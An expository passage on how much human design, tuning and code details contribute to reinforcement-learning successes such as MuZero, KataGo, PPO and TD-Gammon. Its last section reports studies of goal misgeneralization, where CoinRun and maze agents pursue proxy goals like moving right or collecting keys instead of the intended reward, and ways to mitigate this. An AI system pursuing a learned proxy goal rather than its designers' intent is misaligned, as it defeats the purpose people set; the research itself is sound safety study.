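The function h turns the recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no assigned meaning. Given a hidden state and a possible action, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function f takes a hidden state and produces the same two outputs as AlphaZero's network. To look three moves ahead, the program applies g three times without constructing a board.

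In training, the researchers take a stretch of a real game and feed in the actions played. They adjust all three functions so that the predictions for the next five steps match the observed rewards, the result of the game and the choices of the search. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for these predictions, so it need not describe the position.

According to the paper's abstract, MuZero succeeded "without any knowledge of the game rules", but the appendices show that it still had some. The table compares how the two programs obtained each kind of information in board games.

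| Information | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move in the search | Rules | Learned |
| Legal moves deeper in the search | Rules | Learned |
| Endings inside the search | Rules | Learned |
| Legal moves in the current position | Rules | Rules |
| Result of a finished game | Rules | Rules |
| Encoding of boards and moves | Designed by people | Designed by people |

The clearest exception is the list of legal moves in the current position. The game software supplies this list, so MuZero's search never includes an illegal move as the next move. A chess teacher gives similar help by pointing out a student's illegal moves, but does not usually list every legal move at each turn.

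The encoding contains rule information too. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero's network the last 100 positions instead of eight, so that it could predict draws correctly. This length matches the rule that a game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without progress. Chess moves are encoded as eight planes showing the starting square, the destination and any promotion. The engineers also specified that board games have no rewards before the end. MuZero is more accurately described as searching without being given the rules for what happens after a move.

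MuZero, which searches with a learned model, slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go with a smaller network. When it was given 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training, it still matched a program that searched with the true rules.

MuZero also set records on Atari, beating R2D2, the previous best system, in 42 of 57 games. These results address Marcus's complaint that DeepMind had not reported how its board-game methods performed on Atari. For Atari, however, the engineers used 50 simulations per move instead of 800, added a discount factor of 0.997 and adopted Pohlen and colleagues' method of compressing returns. Searching with a learned model can't help much if the program has never found a reward to learn from, and MuZero still averaged zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

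The Atari experiments also show that tree search can help in training, contrary to Marcus's view that it was of little value in Atari because short-term tactics were enough. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with a form of Q-learning, the family of methods that includes DQN, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. In Ms. Pac-Man, the altered program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Marcus was nearly right about search at play time, since MuZero played well with its network alone and more than about 100 simulations brought no improvement.

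MuZero therefore refutes the claim that programmers must supply a complete simulator, but it supports Marcus's emphasis on search. It has less built-in knowledge k than AlphaZero, but its algorithm a includes the same kind of search. Marcus had also said he would be astonished if a Go program learned as well in comparable time without convolution or something like it. MuZero did not test that prediction because it still uses convolution.

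### The price of leaving Go knowledge out

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) provides the best measurement of how much extra computation a program needs when it learns without special knowledge of Go. Wu's program, KataGo, starts from random play and learns only from its own games, like AlphaZero, but it also contains some knowledge of Go. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs). Wu estimates that KataGo reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 50.

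Most of the saving came from components that don't depend on knowledge of Go. Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out one component at a time, and calculated how much longer each version needed to reach the same strength.

| Component | Specific to Go? | Increase in training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search between moves | No | 1.37 times |
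| Forcing exploration, then removing it from the training targets | No | 1.25 times |
| Summaries of the whole board inside the network | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Go features and rules about passing | Yes | 1.55 times |

The two Go-specific components together speed up training by a factor of about 2.6, and the four general ones by about 3.6. These figures are approximate because they multiply factors from separate experiments, and Wu suspects that longer runs would have shown larger effects. The remaining difference from ELF is probably due to software and hardware. If 2.6 is roughly right, KataGo without its Go knowledge would have needed about 50 days instead of 19, and would still have used far less computation than ELF.

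Predicting ownership shows why such knowledge helps. Suppose the program loses because it misjudged one corner. The game's result shows only that something was wrong. If the network also has to predict who will own each of the 361 points, the errors appear in that corner, and training can correct how the network evaluates it. This target is specific to Go, because chess has no territory, but Wu thinks that whenever a result depends on several parts, predicting the parts should help.

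KataGo's input features include the number of empty points next to a group of stones and whether the group can be captured in a "ladder", a chase that may run diagonally across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A convolutional network combines information from neighboring points, layer by layer, so it has difficulty tracking a chase across the board. KataGo's engineers avoided this difficulty by calculating whether the ladder works and adding the result to the input.

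Wu concludes that AlphaZero succeeded without handcrafted features but is "far from obsoleting them". They save time but aren't necessary for superhuman play. Wu's result also suggests that they may not have held AlphaGo Master back. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo later became the strongest public Go program, but by then its networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original.

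One KataGo network plays on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under several versions of the rules. This answers another of Marcus's points, that the programs would need retraining for a board of a different size. But Wu trained the network on these sizes and rules and designed parts of it to adjust to the width of the board. People can often manage an unfamiliar board without such preparation.

Braun's 2026 chess program trained for two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs, which shows how much less computing power self-play now needs. Like KataGo, it makes additional predictions during training, in its case about the next search result and the remaining length of the game. About half of its games start from saved positions where promising alternatives remain unexplored. Braun attributes the program's strength to the whole system and does not measure the contribution of chess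 knowledge separately, so there is no chess equivalent of Wu's factor of 2.6. He considered tuning his settings on small Go boards, where experiments need less computing power, but decided after some trial games that the results were unlikely to transfer. AlphaZero showed that the same settings can work for several games, but people may still need to adapt them to each game to get the most out of limited computing power.

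## Tuning, network design and undocumented code choices

Engineers usually choose a system's settings by training it, looking at the results and trying again, just as they do when revising its reward. These settings are called hyperparameters, and training normally doesn't change them. They include the learning rate, the number and size of the network's layers, the discount factor and the length of training.

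A setting counts more against a claim of learning from scratch if people chose it by trying several values on the task and keeping the best one, because the choice then reflects what they learned from that task's results. A setting fixed before the system ran on the task can't reflect those results. Mnih and colleagues tuned DQN's settings on five games, including Breakout, before running it on the other 44, so the results on those 44 games are better evidence for the claim.

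Tuning can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose an engineer tries 20 settings that all work equally well and runs each once. Chance alone will spread out the scores, and the best will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Rerunning the best setting with new random seeds would show whether its advantage was real, because a lucky score would fall back toward the average.

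*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* describes a partial safeguard. The researchers combined Rainbow with another algorithm, and the combination did poorly with one of Rainbow's original settings. They tried four other values on five games and kept the best. They excluded those five games when they later repeated training on 14 others to check that the results were stable, but their scores for the full set of games still included the five.

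### Random seeds and dropped runs

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, including the network's initial weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper reports only one, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often.

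Averages of five runs were the best evidence available in much of the field. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also published only their best runs. If scores follow a bell curve, reporting the best five of ten runs raises the average by about 0.7 standard deviations.

One success is enough to show that a system learned a task, even if a paper leaves out failed runs. But without those runs, readers can't tell how often the system fails, and so how much the success depended on people rerunning it until it worked.

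Henderson and colleagues also changed the sizes of the network's layers. With two layers of 64 units, PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. With layers of 400 and 300 units, it scored 61 and −1,180. An engineer who had tried only the larger network might have concluded that PPO can't learn Hopper. Another algorithm, DDPG, scored higher on HalfCheetah with the larger network, so the larger network wasn't worse in general. Henderson and colleagues suggest that PPO would have needed other changes alongside the larger network, such as a different learning rate.

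Results also varied between implementations of the same algorithm. Three public versions of the algorithm TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same main settings. The lowest score came from the version used for comparison in the paper that introduced PPO, although that version did about as well as the original on Hopper. A researcher who compares a new method with a weak version of an old one will overestimate the improvement.

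### Where PPO's advantage came from

PPO is a successor to TRPO. Both algorithms try to keep each update from changing the policy too much, because the agent's experience comes from the old policy and says little about a very different one. TRPO sets a limit on the average difference between the old and new policies. PPO uses a simpler method based on the ratio

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to an action a in a state s. Training maximizes the average of

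min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average action, and "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 30 percent under the old policy, the objective stops improving once its probability under the new policy reaches 36 percent.

OpenAI's code for PPO contained nine further changes that the PPO paper mentioned only briefly or not at all. They include rescaling the rewards and observations, starting the network with specially scaled weights, and lowering the learning rate during training. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of these changes from that of the algorithm by training PPO and TRPO with and without them on three simulated robots. Each average covered at least 80 agents.

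| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last rows, where PPO leads TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d. Without the additions, PPO scored 56 points less than TRPO on that task, so the additions account for the whole lead. Adding them to PPO accounts for 371 points of the 470-point lead on Hopper and 132 of the 220-point lead on Humanoid.

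TRPO with additions even beat PPO on Humanoid, but that comparison is less fair because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO, while PPO used OpenAI's standard combination. Comparing the two algorithms without additions avoids this problem and shows only small differences.

They also removed PPO's clipping, which many researchers considered the reason for its success, and kept a tuned set of additions. This version scored higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping and no additions. Clipping may matter less than expected because it has no effect on the first step of each round of updates, when the old and new policies are identical and the ratio ρ between them is 1. The size of that step depends on the learning rate and the slope of the objective, and a large step can move the policy well past the intended range.

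None of the nine additions contains facts about walking or hopping, so none would need replacing for another task, and by that test they are not domain knowledge. They are evidence against a different claim, that the published algorithm explains the result.

### What the default settings already contain

In the largest of these studies, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. When they picked all the choices at random, the agents learned little or nothing, so the team started from settings close to OpenAI's defaults for PPO and varied one group of related choices at a time. The defaults evidently reflected a lot that people had learned from earlier experiments.

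One of the most important choices, though papers rarely mention it, was the size of the initial weights in the policy network's last layer. Making them 100 times smaller raised the average score during training on Humanoid by 66 percent. With small weights, the robot's first actions are close to zero whatever it observes, so it starts with gentle movements. Rescaling the observations was crucial on every robot except Hopper. Rescaling the value estimates was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but made Walker2d significantly worse, so an engineer has to try it to know whether to use it.

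Andrychowicz and colleagues found that PPO's objective beat the alternatives on four of the five robots. This doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, because TRPO was not among the alternatives, and starting from PPO's default settings may have favored PPO. On network design, however, Henderson and colleagues usually got the best results with ReLU, a function applied between the network's layers, while Andrychowicz and colleagues got the worst results with it. The two studies used different programs and surrounding settings, and such choices affect one another, so advice about one setting may hold only for the system in which it was tested.

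*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists the details a programmer has to copy to reproduce OpenAI's results. Thirteen apply to all tasks, nine to Atari, nine to robots and other tasks with continuous actions, five to networks with memory, and one to games where the agent makes several choices at once. A new program that included them closely matched the original's scores, but the post doesn't measure what each detail contributes.

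Even the official PPO code changed over time, and three versions of it have reported Breakout scores of 274.8, 114.3 and 409.3. These scores come from separate reports, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap. But a reader who knows only that a system used "PPO" can't tell which score to expect.

Some choices in the code have no known justification. The wrapper that presses fire in Breakout spread through copied code, and according to the ICLR Blog Track post, nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI seems to know where it came from. The official program also plays as many games in parallel as the computer has processors. This number affects how much experience goes into each update, so the same code can train differently on a different machine.

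The problem extends beyond games and robots to language models. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) describes often overlooked details in the code that OpenAI released with its 2019 work on training language models from human feedback.

### Whether good settings carry over

In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) used about 108,000 training runs to test whether the same settings work everywhere. If they did, tuning on a few games would reveal little about the others, and engineers could reuse old settings without further search. The researchers varied 12 kinds of settings in two relatives of DQN, on 26 Atari games, with five seeds each. Runs lasted either 100,000 or 10 million decisions.

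They ranked the values of each setting by final score and measured how far each value moved in the rankings when the conditions changed. For a setting with n possible values, their measure is the average over those values of

(highest rank − lowest rank) / (n − 1)

A result of 0 means the order never changed. Suppose three batch sizes rank first, second and third in one game, and third, second and first in another. Their ranks change by 2, 0 and 2 places. Dividing each change by 2 gives 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. Values whose scores overlap share a rank, which keeps small random differences from counting as changes.

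As expected for closely related algorithms, the best values mostly carried over from one to the other. They mostly did not carry over from short runs to long ones, and carried over least between games. For batch size, the number of stored experiences the network learns from at once, the ranking of values in Kangaroo was nearly the reverse of the ranking in Gopher. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single combination of settings will perform strongly in every game.

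This result makes DQN's use of the same settings for all 49 games more impressive. Those settings can't have been ideal for every game, so its scores probably understate what the algorithm could do with tuning for each game. The result also means that tuning a system's settings separately for each task gives it real help with each one.

Settings chosen for long training runs have misled researchers about which algorithm is better in short ones. A program called SimPLe beat Rainbow when both had only 100,000 decisions to learn from, but Rainbow's settings came from runs 500 times as long. When other researchers changed those settings, for example by updating the network after every decision instead of every fourth one, Rainbow beat SimPLe. The original comparison had therefore tested the settings as much as the algorithms. Engineers sometimes also change settings partway through a run, as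 OpenAI did with its program for the video game Dota 2.

### Choosing the games and the human opponent

The choice of test tasks can also decide which system looks best. In Henderson and colleagues' experiments, DDPG scored four times as much as TRPO on HalfCheetah but about half as much on Hopper. Castro found that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can depend on which Atari games are averaged. He recommends tuning on one set of games and testing on another, and notes that this practice has become less common. Researchers often tune and test on the same games, so their scores don't show how well the settings would work on new games.

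Atari researchers usually combine scores from different games by comparing them with a human's:

human-normalized score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 percent and the professional games tester whom Mnih and colleagues employed gets 100 percent. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how well this tester played. In Bowling, random play scored 35 and the tester scored 161, so Pohlen and colleagues' score of 216 comes to 144 percent. If 100 percent were instead a perfect game of 300 points, the same score would come to 68 percent.

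*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* compares Rainbow's scores with world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400 percent, while Rainbow's median was about 200 percent. On a scale where the record is 100 percent, Rainbow's originally reported scores have a median of 4.2 percent, and it beat the record in only two games.

Testing conditions also affected scores. When the researchers retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick inputs and no signal for lost lives, its median score fell from 4.2 to 2.6 percent of the record scale. That drop is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow. Time limits also matter because good agents never die in some games, such as Atlantis, where they score about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five.

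World records are a demanding standard because they are the best results of many dedicated players, often after hours of play. An agent can fall far short of them and still play better than most people. It is therefore fair to call a system that matches the tester "human-level", as long as the reader knows that this means one person, but not "superhuman". Later systems did much better against the records. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists four with medians between 25 and 51 percent, one of them after training on 10 billion frames.

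### Learning rules found by machines

Most of the choices in this section concern how an agent learns from its experience. For example, people wrote and tuned the rule DQN uses to update its estimates. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a machine find the update rule instead.

Their method, DiscoRL, has two nested levels of learning. At the lower level, many agents play games, and each has a network with weights θ. A separate network, with weights η, receives a record of what happened to an agent and produces targets for it. The agent then adjusts θ so that its policy and predictions move closer to those targets:

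θ′ = U(θ, η, experience)

At the upper level, the method adjusts η to increase the average reward that agents trained this way earn across all the training environments. The learning rule is what the separate network has learned to do. In DQN, people decided that the network should predict the return. DiscoRL also gives its agents predictions with no assigned meaning, and the search determines how they are used. Oh and colleagues found that some of them forecast large rewards or how random the agent's upcoming choices would be.

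The blogger davidlxu (2026) reports in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* that a rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, more than any earlier rule designed by people. This human-normalized score, equivalent to 1,386 percent, is an average over the middle half of the games. It is well below the median world record on the same scale, although the two figures use different kinds of average.

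Disco57 was found by a search on the same 57 Atari games used to test it, so its Atari score is weaker evidence that the rule is general than its results on games outside the search. It also worked on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, on the survival game Crafter, and on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. Another rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and performed better still. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had earlier used only toy environments to find a rule that could learn Atari games to some extent.

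The search replaces some human choices, but people still make others at a higher level. They chose the training environments, with their observations, actions and rewards. They designed both kinds of network and decided what information the rule receives. They also decided that the rule would set targets for a policy and predictions, which limits the rules the search can find. They chose the search method and its settings too. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had seldom compared search methods.

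An agent that learns NetHack with the Disco57 learning rule starts with random weights, and nobody tuned the rule on NetHack. In that respect, it is closer to learning from scratch than an agent whose engineers adjusted the rule after watching it play. But Disco57 was itself learned from the experience of a large population of earlier agents, playing games that people selected.

Google DeepMind has since used a language model to search for learning rules. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve, a program that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, found new algorithms for games with hidden information. One is a variant of regret minimization, a family of methods in which a player learns from how much better its other options would have done. The search built on ideas that people had already developed, and the language model had learned to write code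 largely from human examples.

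## Tests of how much the hand-made parts contribute

Wu measured how much parts of KataGo contributed by leaving them out one at a time. This method can't be used for the observation, the reward or the game itself, because every agent needs them. To find out what the hand-made parts contribute, researchers can also let the agent learn something that engineers normally set, train a much simpler learner in the same environment, or change the environment after training and check whether the behavior persists.

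### Letting the agent learn the settings

This test starts with a working agent and a list of its hand-made parts. For each part, the researchers build a replacement that adjusts itself during training. They then train the agent with the hand-made part, with the learned replacement and, where possible, with neither, keeping everything else the same. If the agent does as well with the learned replacement, it could have learned what the engineers supplied. Finally, the researchers run the agents on unfamiliar tasks without retuning, because a hand-made part may contain knowledge of the tasks it was designed for.

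Hessel and colleagues applied this procedure to the standard Atari settings. Their agent was an actor-critic, which trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of the expected return (the critic), and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate. The researchers trained a separate agent for each of 57 games, with eight seeds per game, and compared median human-normalized scores.

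The fully adaptive agent learned four things that DQN's engineers had fixed. At each decision, it chose an action and how many times to repeat it, up to six. It adjusted its discount factor by checking, on fresh experience, which direction of change would have improved the undiscounted return. It used PopArt to rescale its learning targets instead of clipping rewards. It received the full-color screen at its original size, and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, replaced the stack of four small grey pictures.

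The learned action repeat did almost as well as the fixed repeat of four. An agent with no repeat kept up for the first 100 million frames and then leveled off, perhaps because it explored less. The learned discount factor did slightly better than the fixed one, and its value varied widely between games. The effective horizon grew to about 1,000 decisions in Robotank but shrank in Double Dunk. An agent trained without discounting did very poorly overall, although it beat Rainbow at Bowling.

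The recurrent network that used the full screen beat the agent that used the standard pictures. An agent can therefore cope with flickering objects and hidden motion without hand-made processing. The result doesn't show that the processing was harmful, because the agent that used the standard pictures also had no memory beyond its four frames.

Clipping was the exception, because the clipped agent kept a significant lead over the PopArt agent. PopArt still did better in several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck with a poor strategy. Both methods control the size of the corrections to the network, so Hessel and colleagues suspect that the lead comes partly from clipping's built-in assumption that scoring often is a good strategy in Atari. If they are right, part of the lead is due to human knowledge about Atari that the PopArt agent didn't learn for itself.

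They then tested two agents, one with all the hand-made settings and one with all the learned replacements, on 28 simulated control tasks. They tuned neither agent for these tasks and made only the changes the tasks required, such as removing the convolutional layers because the observations were not images. The agent with the learned replacements did much better on average and was rarely worse on any single task. It also averaged higher than an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, though the tuned agent did better on a few.

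Clipping can't explain this result, because every reward in the control tasks lies between 0 and 1 and clipping leaves it unchanged. The lack of memory is also unlikely to be the main cause, since a single observation reveals the full state in all but one of the tasks. The remaining possible causes are the fixed repeat, the fixed discount factor and the missing rescaling, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It does show that settings that look neutral on Atari can hurt performance elsewhere.

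Changing one setting also shifts others, which complicates these tests. The action repeat, for example, affects both the horizon and the size of the returns. Suppose an agent earns 1 point every 20 frames. With a repeat of four and a discount factor of 0.99, it earns 0.2 points per decision and the return is about 0.2 × 100, or 20. If an engineer removes the repeat and changes nothing else, the agent earns 0.05 points per decision and the return falls to 5. The corrections to the network also shrink, so the old learning rate may be too low. To restore the horizon, the engineer must raise the discount factor to 0.9975, which brings the return back to 0.05 × 400, or 20.

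A researcher who removed only the repeat could therefore attribute the effect of an unsuitable discount factor to the missing repeat. Hessel and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their agent without a repeat still learned its own discount factor.

They also built a small task that shows how sensitive an agent can be to a fixed action repeat. Eleven positions form a circle. One action moves the agent forward one position, the other leaves it in place, and the agent is rewarded only for choosing to stay at the eleventh position. With a fixed repeat of 5, the agent can get there in two decisions. With a repeat of 4, it overshoots and needs eight decisions, going around the circle almost three times. An agent that chose its own repeat quickly learned a suitable one.

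People still make design choices when an agent learns some of its settings. Hessel and colleagues picked the learning rate from three candidates on Atari, took another setting from earlier papers, and chose the maximum action repeat and the speeds at which PopArt and the discount factor adjusted. The test also didn't measure the effect of parts that nobody replaced. All of their Atari agents still learned from the game's score and used the joystick inputs that the ALE offered.

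### Training a simpler learner on the same game

One test is to replace the learning algorithm with the simplest one that might work, while keeping the observations, actions and rewards the same. If the simple learner also succeeds, much of the original system's success comes from the environment and the interface. One such comparison used the Brute, which outscored DQN in some Atari games without using the screen.

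The best-known case concerns backgammon. Two players roll dice and race their pieces around a track, and a player who lands on a lone opposing piece sends it back to the start. Tesauro trained a network to estimate each side's chance of winning from any position. To choose a move, the program rated every position it could reach and picked the best one. After each move, a method called temporal-difference learning adjusted the network's weights w:

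Δw = α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ)(∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Pₜ is the estimate at move t, ∇Pₜ is the change in the weights that would raise that estimate fastest, and α is the learning rate. If the network gives White a 50 percent chance of winning and then a 60 percent chance after the next move, the rule raises the first estimate and, by less, the estimates before it. Tesauro set λ to 0.7, so the correction has 70 percent of its strength one move back and 49 percent two moves back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Pₜ₊₁.

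The 198 inputs recorded how many pieces each side had at each location and whose turn it was. Tesauro compared networks by their results against Gammontool, a commercial program.

| Network | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 1% |
| Plain board, trained on a human expert's choices | 59.4% |
| Plain board, trained by self-play | 66.2% |
| Hand-crafted features added, trained by self-play | 71%, still improving |

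The self-taught network given only the plain board as input also played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-crafted features. These features encoded expert concepts, such as the strength of a blockade or the probability of being hit.

Adding the same features to the self-taught network raised its score. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) explains that version 1.0 of TD-Gammon and all later versions built on the network with these features. Later versions also searched ahead. Version 2.1 lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Tesauro's claim of zero built-in knowledge therefore applies to the network without these features, which played at a strong intermediate level, but not to version 2.1, which nearly matched the world's best players.

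Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much even the intermediate result depended on temporal-difference learning. They used almost the same board encoding and a similar network with 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. They replaced Tesauro's learning rule with hill-climbing, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

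In each round, they added random noise to the weights of the current champion to produce a challenger. The two played pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, which removed some of the luck. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, the champion moved a small step toward it:

champion ← 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

The small step reduced the risk of losing a good player to a lucky one. As the champions improved, Pollack and Blair required challengers to win five games out of six and later seven out of eight. Hill-climbing uses only the overall result of each match, with no information about which position or move led to a win.

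After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a public program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences. The earliest champions had won none. Pollack and Blair's best player won about 45 percent, which they believed was roughly the level of Tesauro's self-taught networks. They concluded that temporal-difference learning gave some advantage but "was not essential", and that self-play and the nature of backgammon had contributed greatly. *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, an earlier version of the paper, had attributed the success to those two factors alone.

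Pollack and Blair offered several reasons why backgammon is a good game for a weak learner. The dice lead the players into varied positions, and even games between random players eventually end. The result also stays open for a long time, whereas in Monopoly an early lead tends to grow. To measure this, they took 100 self-play games at each stage and finished each one 200 times with different dice. As long as the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15 and 85 percent. Almost every move can therefore still affect the result, so the learner can learn something from it.

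Self-play helped by supplying an opponent of the right strength. Pollack and Blair also trained players against fixed opponents, which were champions saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. Against the weakest, learning was fast at first but tapered off as the learner began to win easily. Against the strongest, the learner rarely won at first and so improved very slowly. A comparable player trained by self-play did better than all the players trained against fixed opponents.

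These advantages come from people's choice of game and training method, so they would not normally be listed as prior knowledge. Tesauro, for example, picked backgammon partly for its randomness.

Hill-climbing also needed human help. When Pollack and Blair repeated their experiment ten times with the same settings, only one of the ten players was competitive. They had raised the number of wins a challenger needed at times that suited the first run but were too early for most of the others. When they instead raised it whenever challengers were succeeding more than 15 percent of the time, all ten players became competitive, though none was quite as good as the original player.

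Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that the two methods were not close in strength. He tested his old networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each. The one with the same number of hidden units as Pollack and Blair's network won 55.7 percent. He estimated that the gap between this and their network's 40 to 45 percent corresponds to about 400 to 550 points in the rating system for human players, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. His network was at a slight disadvantage in the test because it had learned to play for double-value wins, which the test counted as ordinary wins.

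Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41 percent at best. The network's weights were still very small when it stopped improving, and he thought this explained its weakness. Each hidden unit applies the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to its input x. When x is close to zero, this is almost exactly

1/2 + x/4

which is a straight line. A network whose units all behave this way can only add up a fixed value for each piece at each location. It can learn that lone pieces are bad, but not that a location is valuable early in the game and a liability near the end. Pubeval also adds up fixed values in this way, so a network that had learned anything more complex should have been able to beat it.

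Tesauro's result refutes the claim that hill-climbing had matched his networks' playing strength. But the hill-climbing experiment still shows that an agent can progress from random moves to respectable backgammon with an extremely weak learning method. Tesauro had reported in 1995 that adding up fixed values was enough to play better than a typical human beginner. He expected this approach to work much less well in chess or Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it. A plain description of the board is therefore more helpful in backgammon than in those games, although "raw board" describes the input equally well in all three.

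The comparison can't show how to divide the credit into percentages, because a different simple learner, or more training, might have narrowed the gap. A failure by hill-climbing would have been even less informative, because it could have had a cause unrelated to backgammon. Nine of the ten repeated runs did fail at first, because of a badly timed setting. Pollack and Blair recommend that once people have refined an environment to suit a learning method, they should test the environment with "the weakest possible algorithm", so that the method doesn't get credit that belongs to the environment.

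### Changing the world after training

In the remaining test, researchers take a trained agent, change something that stayed the same throughout its training, and run the agent again without further learning. The change should not make the intended task harder, so that a lower score reflects what the agent relied on rather than added difficulty. Researchers also need a baseline, such as the scores of people playing the changed game or of an agent trained on it.

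Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then placed it at random in other accessible spots. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

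The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its goal is not the intended one. The intended reward was 10 for touching the coin, but in all 100,000 training levels, a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end would have given the same result. A policy that goes right therefore earned as much as one that looks for the coin. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the levels varied in layout but not in where the coin was.

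The raw score in this test can be misleading, because an agent often touches the coin by accident on its way to the right. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent that had no reason to seek the coin got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall passable, and the agent went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. Its value estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The agent had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, moving right in its policy and being near the wall in its value estimates.

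The substitute can be a color or an object instead of a direction. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned to follow color rather than shape. In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which each required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, including those they couldn't use.

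Designers can change which goal an agent learns by making small changes to the training levels, without changing the reward function. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels, agents pursued the moved coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

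The way a training program selects levels also affects which goal an agent learns. A policy's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the return it gets. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a hundred, a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 1 percent of its average reward, so training on the average does little to correct it. Its regret on that level, however, can be as large as the full reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared two ways of choosing levels in small grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels learned the wrong goal. Methods that favored levels with high regret were more reliable at avoiding this, though they didn't always find the best policy.

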